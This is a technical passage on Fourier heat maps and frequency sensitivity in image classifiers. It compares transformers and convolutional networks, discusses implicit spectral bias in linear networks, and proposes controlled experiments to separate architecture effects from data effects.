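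The reduced contrast may also make a network's sensitive range look wider. Some adversarially trained networks lose accuracy on low-contrast images even without noise, and a network that starts close to the 50% threshold needs little noise in any band to cross it.

Subramanian and colleagues point out that filtering and added noise give different results in people too, so the difference between reliance and fragility is not limited to artificial networks.

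### A disagreement about transformers

In Krishnamachari and colleagues' gradient spectra, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while the sensitivity of a ResNet-18 and the convolutional network BiT declined at high frequencies. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that transformers rely more on phase and low frequencies than convolutional networks do.

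One study compared attacks that change the magnitudes of an image's Fourier coefficients, their phases or the pixels directly. The pixel attack worked best against two ResNets, and the phase attack worked best against the transformers ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. The phase attack's changes were mainly at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at low frequencies for the transformers. Limiting the phase attack to high frequencies made it least effective against ViT-B but more effective against ResNet-50.

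The gain against ResNet-50 is odd, because an attack that can use all frequencies can also use only the high ones, so a perfect search would do at least as well without the restriction. The results must partly reflect how well the optimisation worked.

Differences between the models seem an unlikely explanation, because both groups took pretrained networks from the same software library, PyTorch Image Models, so their transformers may be similar or even identical. Training can matter, though. DeiT-S, a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, responded to the attacks more like a ResNet. That changed when Kim and colleagues tested a version trained without the imitation.

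The type of attack probably explains more. If a coefficient has magnitude M, shifting its phase by an angle δ changes it by

$$\big|Me^{\sqrt{-1}(\varphi+\delta)}-Me^{\sqrt{-1}\varphi}\big| = 2M\,|\sin(\delta/2)|$$

which is at most 2M. A phase attack can therefore make large changes only where the image already has strong content, and in photographs that is mostly at low frequencies. This makes it more like filtering than like a heat map. But the limit applies equally to attacks on ResNet-50, where the changes were mainly at high frequencies, so it can't explain the contrast between the two architectures.

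Kim and colleagues also tested reliance by combining the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another and checking which image's class the network predicted. ViT-B predicted the class of the image that supplied the phases in 33.92% of cases, compared with 2.04% for ResNet-50. Phase determines where edges and shapes appear, so the transformer seems to depend more on this structure. However, the test covers all frequencies together, so it gives no evidence about low ones in particular.

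If Kim and colleagues' results mainly reflect which frequencies a model relies on, and the gradient spectrum reflects which frequencies it is fragile to, both can be right. For example, Bai and colleagues' ViT-B did well on images with only low frequencies but was fragile to fine patterns.

The gradient spectrum method may widen the gap, because summing over rings favours high frequencies and a gradient at the clean image may not predict well how a transformer responds to larger changes. Kim and colleagues tracked the internal features of ViT-B and Swin-B as they gradually increased a perturbation. The direction in which the features moved changed sharply under the pixel attack but stayed nearly constant under the phase attack.

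A fair test would apply both a heat map and filtering to the same trained transformer and ResNet. It should average the gradient power in each ring instead of summing it, and compare pixel attacks limited to low frequencies with attacks of equal norm limited to high frequencies. If the transformer were still more fragile than the ResNet at high frequencies and still relied more on low ones, the choice of measure would explain most of the disagreement.

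## What a map can say about inductive bias

A Fourier heat map describes one trained network on one set of test images. Researchers often want to draw a more general conclusion from it about inductive bias, meaning which solutions the network's architecture and training procedure tend to produce when several fit the training data equally well. Tsuzuku and Sato made such an inference when they attributed the sensitive spots in their maps to convolution.

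A map alone can't support that inference, because the images may determine which frequencies a network responds to. If the classes in a dataset differ only in broad shapes, every accurate network has to respond to low frequencies, and two architectures with opposite biases could produce much the same map. A bright cell also shows only that the network is fragile to perturbations at that frequency, not that it uses the frequency to classify clean images.

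### Varying one cause at a time

To find out whether a feature of a map comes from the architecture, the images or the training procedure, an experimenter has to change one of the three and keep the other two the same. The experimenter also has to train several models in each setting, because random starting weights affect the result. Published comparisons each meet only some of these requirements.

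| What changes | Comparison | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Tsuzuku and Sato: perceptron and convolutional networks | margin, depth, training length |
| Architecture | Ortega Caro and colleagues: linear networks with different connections | the measure is the spectrum of attacks, not a heat map |
| Images | Krishnamachari and colleagues: one architecture on CIFAR-10 and SVHN | training length, learning rate |
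| Images | Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues: low and high frequencies swapped | the measure is the margin, not a heat map |
| Training method | Yin and colleagues: natural, Gaussian and adversarial training | clean accuracy |
| Random seed | Soklaski and colleagues: four runs per network | averages hide differences between runs |

The training images and the training method aren't entirely separate causes. Gaussian data augmentation, for example, is a training method that works by changing the images the network learns from, so a map of a network trained with it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the images.

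### Why linear convolutional networks favour few frequencies

The best theoretical support for linking maps to architecture comes from linear networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares fully connected networks with convolutional ones whose kernels are as wide as the input. Both kinds can compute exactly the linear classifiers. They differ only in how their layers combine into the classifier's weight image w, so if they learn different classifiers from the same data, the difference comes from how gradient descent acts on those layers.

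When a linear classifier can separate the training data without error, infinitely many weight images fit. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that a fully connected network of any depth approaches the weight image with the smallest l2 norm for a given margin. A convolutional network with L layers, the last of them fully connected, is instead drawn towards solutions of

$$\min_w \sum_k |W(k)|^{2/L} \quad\text{such that}\quad y_n\,s(x_n)\ge 1 \text{ for every training image } x_n$$

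where W is the Fourier transform of w, s is the score and $y_n$ is the label, +1 or −1. This penalty favours sparse spectra, in which most frequencies have zero weight.

The penalty arises because W(k) in a convolutional network is the product of one Fourier coefficient from each layer, and gradient descent favours a small sum of squared weights. The sum needed to reach a given |W(k)| is smallest when all L layers contribute equally, with magnitude $|W(k)|^{1/L}$ each, for a total of $L\,|W(k)|^{2/L}$.

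This example uses a four-layer network and ignores mirror pairs for simplicity. A single coefficient of strength 16 needs a factor of 2 from each layer, and the squared factors add up to a penalty of 4 × 4 = 16. Sixteen coefficients of strength 4 have the same l2 norm, but each has a penalty of 4 × 2 = 8, for a total of 128. The spread-out spectrum therefore has eight times the penalty of the concentrated one. With two layers the ratio is only four, so depth strengthens the preference for concentrated spectra. In a fully connected network with four layers, both weight images have a penalty of 16.

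Convolution determines only the kind of sparsity a linear network favours. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), linear networks that give every input its own multiplier in each layer favour classifiers that use few inputs. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) plots the training paths of these networks alongside those of fully connected and convolutional networks. All three start from the same linear coefficients, so their paths diverge because of their architectures.

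The result predicts that a heat map will have a few bright cells on a dark background, and fewer bright cells as the network gets deeper. It doesn't predict whether those cells lie at low or high frequencies, because that depends on which frequencies separate the classes. If only one frequency separated them, a fully connected network would use it too, and the two maps would match.

The proof assumes that the training loss falls to zero and that the weights, the gradients and the phases of the Fourier coefficients settle. With more than two layers, it guarantees only a stationary point, which no tiny change improves to first order but which may not be the best solution. It also assumes one-dimensional inputs, wrap-around padding and a single output. Gunasekar and colleagues say the result extends directly to images and expect zero padding to make little difference. They suspect that with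 several outputs, even deep fully connected networks acquire a different kind of sparsity preference. They left open the case of kernels narrower than the input, which nearly all practical networks use.

### What small kernels change

Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that small kernels bias a network towards high frequencies, because a pattern confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a few frequencies.

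That principle forces a small kernel's spectrum to spread, but it doesn't by itself favour high frequencies. On a 32 × 32 grid, a kernel that averages 3 × 3 pixels has about 13% of its squared response outside the central 17 × 17 frequencies. A kernel that only copies a pixel has 72% outside, because it responds equally to all frequencies and most of them lie there. An average over the whole image has none outside. A small kernel therefore can't respond only to the lowest frequencies, but training can still produce one that averages pixels or one that picks out fine detail. The final fully connected layer can also reweight the frequencies.

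The experiments give stronger support. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks with kernels 3 to 32 pixels wide on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Smaller kernels produced weight images with a larger share of high frequencies, and extra depth widened the difference. As a control, they trained locally connected networks, which keep the small neighbourhoods but use different weights at each position. These had less energy at high frequencies than convolutional networks, particularly when deep, so the effect seems to need shared weights as well as small kernels.

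Networks with small kernels did not show the preference for few frequencies. Among linear networks with one hidden layer, the sum of the Fourier magnitudes of the weights was 1,598 with full-width kernels, 2,232 with full connections and 2,623 with small kernels. The l2 norms were similar, so the small-kernel networks had the least sparse spectra. Anyone who uses sparsity to explain the bright spots in maps of ordinary convolutional networks has to account for this result.

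### Planting a solution in the data

Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested preference more directly. For each CIFAR-10 class, they generated a fixed random pattern in one frequency band and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network could then classify the images by their content or by the added pattern. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for linear networks with three hidden layers.

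| Network | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Full-width kernels | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Small neighbourhoods, separate weights | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Small kernels, shared weights | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

Without planted patterns, linear networks scored between 35% and 41%. The fully connected and full-width networks could have represented a classifier that used the high-frequency pattern, but they gained almost nothing from it. The network with small shared kernels used it for nearly every image. The strength of the planted patterns differed between bands, so scores can be compared between networks in the same column but not between bands in the same row.

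This is better evidence of inductive bias than a heat map, because the experimenters knew a good solution existed at a chosen frequency and could check which networks found it. It also shows that the bias depends on depth. With one hidden layer, the small-kernel network reached only 53.6% in the high band.

A related test used a planted pattern scattered over a random 20% or 10% of all Fourier coefficients. When the share fell from 20% to 10%, the accuracy of the linear full-width network rose from 70% to 80%, while that of the fully connected network fell from 53% to 45% and that of the small-kernel network from 97% to 92%. Ortega Caro and colleagues interpreted the high scores of both convolutional networks as a preference for sparse spectra. The full-width network's rise in accuracy fits that interpretation, but the small-kernel network's fall gives it little support.

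For larger networks, they measured the spectra of adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10. Perturbations against vision transformers had more low-frequency energy than those against a ResNet-18. They write that they stopped training the ResNet near 80% accuracy to match the transformers, but their table lists 92%, so it is unclear whether the accuracies matched.

A cleaner comparison is between two transformers, one with the usual shared weights for all 4 × 4 pixel patches in the input step and one with separate weights for each patch. Using separate weights barely changed accuracy (80.2% versus 80.1%) but shifted the adversarial perturbations towards lower frequencies. This supports the idea that shared weights influence frequency sensitivity in a modern architecture, though the experiment used attacks rather than single sinusoids.

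### How the training images shape sensitivity

The architectural effect disappeared on MNIST, where the attack spectra of all the linear networks looked alike. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the lack of useful high-frequency content in the digits and conclude that the bias depends on architecture and data together.

Krishnamachari and colleagues changed the images more gradually, training networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and measuring the gradient spectrum. Severe noise, strong blur, JPEG compression and pixelation in the training images all shifted sensitivity towards lower frequencies. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs so that their texture no longer identifies the object, had a similar effect.

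Blur and noise probably act differently. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier directly, each step adds a weighted sum of training images to w. If blur has removed a frequency from every image, W(k) keeps its starting value at that frequency. The map there then shows the random initial weights, or nothing if training shrinks unused weights to zero. Noise leaves fine detail in the images but makes it unreliable, so a classifier does better by giving it less weight.

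For contrastive learning, theory can predict a network's sensitivity from the images. In this kind of training, a network learns without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) studied networks with one convolutional layer, a squaring step, an average over all positions and a final linear layer.

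When the statistics of the images are the same at every position, the best filters for a range of simple alterations are provably sinusoids. The final layer then weights each frequency to balance telling images apart against resisting added noise. The first goal favours frequencies with little power, because amplifying them makes all the outputs vary equally, while the second favours frequencies with more power. As a result, the network uses a subset of frequencies and weights each in inverse proportion to its average power.

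The compromise favours middle frequencies. For image sets whose power falls off evenly in all directions, such as fractal noise, the predicted sensitivity forms a ring around the centre of the spectrum. For CIFAR-10 it forms a diamond, presumably because photographs have more power along the horizontal and vertical axes than along the diagonals. The architecture is the same in both cases, so the images account for the difference in shape.

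Torralba and Weiss trained such networks on six synthetic and three real image sets, and the filters did become sinusoids. But with the stronger alterations common in practice, the filters became localised and the theory no longer described them well. Their measure also differs from a heat map because it records how strongly the network responds to a pure sinusoid, rather than how often adding a sinusoid to a photograph causes an error.

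The theory leaves some room for inductive bias. For the easiest alterations, many sets of frequencies are equally good, and Torralba and Weiss found that the course of gradient descent influences which set the network uses.

### Image frequency and function frequency

Fourier heat maps measure sensitivity to image frequency, which is how fast brightness varies across a picture. Claims about inductive bias often concern function frequency, which is how fast a network's output varies as its input changes. For example, "spectral bias" usually means that networks learn slowly varying functions first.

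The image frequencies a classifier responds to don't determine how rapidly its score oscillates as the image changes. For example, a linear classifier whose weights form a checkerboard responds only to the highest image frequency, yet its score changes linearly with the pattern's strength. A classifier with the score sin(50m), where m is the mean brightness from 0 to 1, responds only to the uniform tint at the centre of the map, but its score goes through almost eight cycles as the image brightens from black to white.

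A heat map made at a single norm can't distinguish these two kinds of variation. To measure function frequency, an experimenter would increase the strength of a single sinusoid in small steps and record the score for each image at every step. A score that changed in a straight line would indicate a low function frequency in that direction, while one that rose and fell repeatedly would indicate a high one.

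The two are related in practice because objects move. If an image slides sideways by t pixels, a wave with j cycles across the image's N-pixel width shifts in phase by 2πjt/N. Its contribution to a linear score goes through j cycles as the image slides across its full width. If a classifier depends on fine patterns, its score changes quickly under small shifts, even though it changes slowly with the strength of each pattern.

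### Absolute and relative sensitivity

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tried to measure how strongly networks prefer simple functions. Earlier measures added up the changes in a network's output along a straight path from one image to another. Chang and colleagues object that a large total may come from a complex function or from a simple one with a steep slope. For example, moving x from 0 to 0.01 changes 100x by 1 but sin(50x) by only 0.48, although 100x is the simpler function.

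Their alternative splits each image into frequency bands and blends one band at a time from the first image to the second. The final measure is the ratio of the network's low-band sensitivity to its high-band sensitivity. Multiplying all outputs by ten doesn't change this ratio.

They tested the measure on image encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, after further training on CIFAR-10. Smoothing the activation functions of a ResNet-50 should make the function it computes simpler. The older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 at every setting, but sensitivity in the high band fell from 2.06 to 1.33. Sensitivity in the low band barely changed, so the ratio of low-band to high-band sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42. This suggests that smoother functions tend to depend less on fine detail, though the link is an experimental finding and isn't true by definition.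 For a ResNet-101, the ratio rose less regularly.

A network with larger margins makes fewer errors in every cell of the heat map, so we can infer little from its overall error rate about which frequencies it favours. Ratios between cells remove this overall difference between networks, as long as the patterns are too weak to saturate the map.

A relative measure still describes the trained function, not the architecture. The sensitivities that Chang and colleagues first measured on CIFAR-10 give a ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity of 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 1.12 for ResNet-101. After ten more epochs of training on new images, the ratios were 1.59 and 0.57, so the ranking of the two architectures reversed.

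### What single sinusoids miss

A network may respond to combinations of frequencies. For instance, a sharp edge consists of many waves whose crests line up, and a unit that detects this alignment may barely react to one extra wave. Strided layers, which mix frequencies, also respond to combinations. Adding sinusoids in pairs would reveal some of these interactions, but a 32 × 32 grid has 131,841 pairs of distinct patterns. Testing each pair on 1,000 images would take about 132 million classifications, even with only one choice of phases per pair.

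Sinusoids are also poorly suited to finding local features. A pattern of norm 4 spreads over the whole image, so the part of it inside an 8 × 8 region of a CIFAR-10 picture has a norm of only about 1. A detector for an eye or a wheel in that region could be very sensitive to a change concentrated there and still have little effect on the map.

Shuffling an image tests more directly whether a network relies on local features. Krishnamachari and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 test images into a 2 × 2 grid and rearranged the pieces, which breaks up the overall shape but keeps local detail. The naturally trained network still classified 66.5% of these images correctly and the noise-trained one 62.9%, compared with 45.2% for the adversarially trained one. Noise training and adversarial training had similar effects on Yin and colleagues' maps, but the shuffling results suggest that the resulting networks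 use quite different features.

Finally, a classifier can have a blank map and still be very sensitive to many frequencies combined, as was true of the linear classifier with equal weight at every frequency. The dense weight spectra of the small-kernel linear networks suggest that maps of ordinary convolutional networks are particularly at risk of missing this sensitivity.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

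A good test would use images in which the experimenter can separately control each frequency's power and its usefulness for classification. The two differ because a frequency can be strong in every image and still carry no information about the class. One could take photographs, adjust the average power at each frequency, and add a different pattern for each class in a chosen band. The pattern's strength relative to the ordinary variation in its band should be the same for every band, so that all bands would be equally useful to an ideal classifier.

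The networks should include convolutional networks with small and large kernels, a locally connected network, a fully connected network and a transformer. Training each of these five architectures on all three versions of the images, with and without noise augmentation, from five random starts would produce 150 networks. Mapping them all at 32 × 32 pixels would take about 77 million classifications at one norm, fewer than the central part of a single ImageNet map requires on the full validation set.

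Stopping the better networks early matches their accuracy to that of the others, but the networks are then at different stages of learning. The experimenter should therefore map each network twice, once when it reaches a shared accuracy and once at the end of training. To match margins, the experimenter should set the perturbation norm to the same fraction of each network's median distance to the decision boundary, measured with an attack that can use all frequencies. All maps should use only images that every network classifies correctly before perturbation.

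If the bright region moves with the planted pattern in every architecture, the images determine most of the map. If it stays in one place for small kernels whatever the images contain, the map depends mostly on the architecture. The result could also be mixed, with small kernels picking up fine patterns only when these are informative, which would be consistent with the contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

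One more set of images would test whether a bright region at high frequencies indicates a preference for fine patterns. Each class would have a coarse and a fine pattern, either of which is enough to identify it. After training a network on these images, the experimenter would combine the coarse pattern of one class with the fine pattern of another and record which one determines the label. This result would measure the network's preference directly. Comparing it with the map for each network would show how often the inference is correct.
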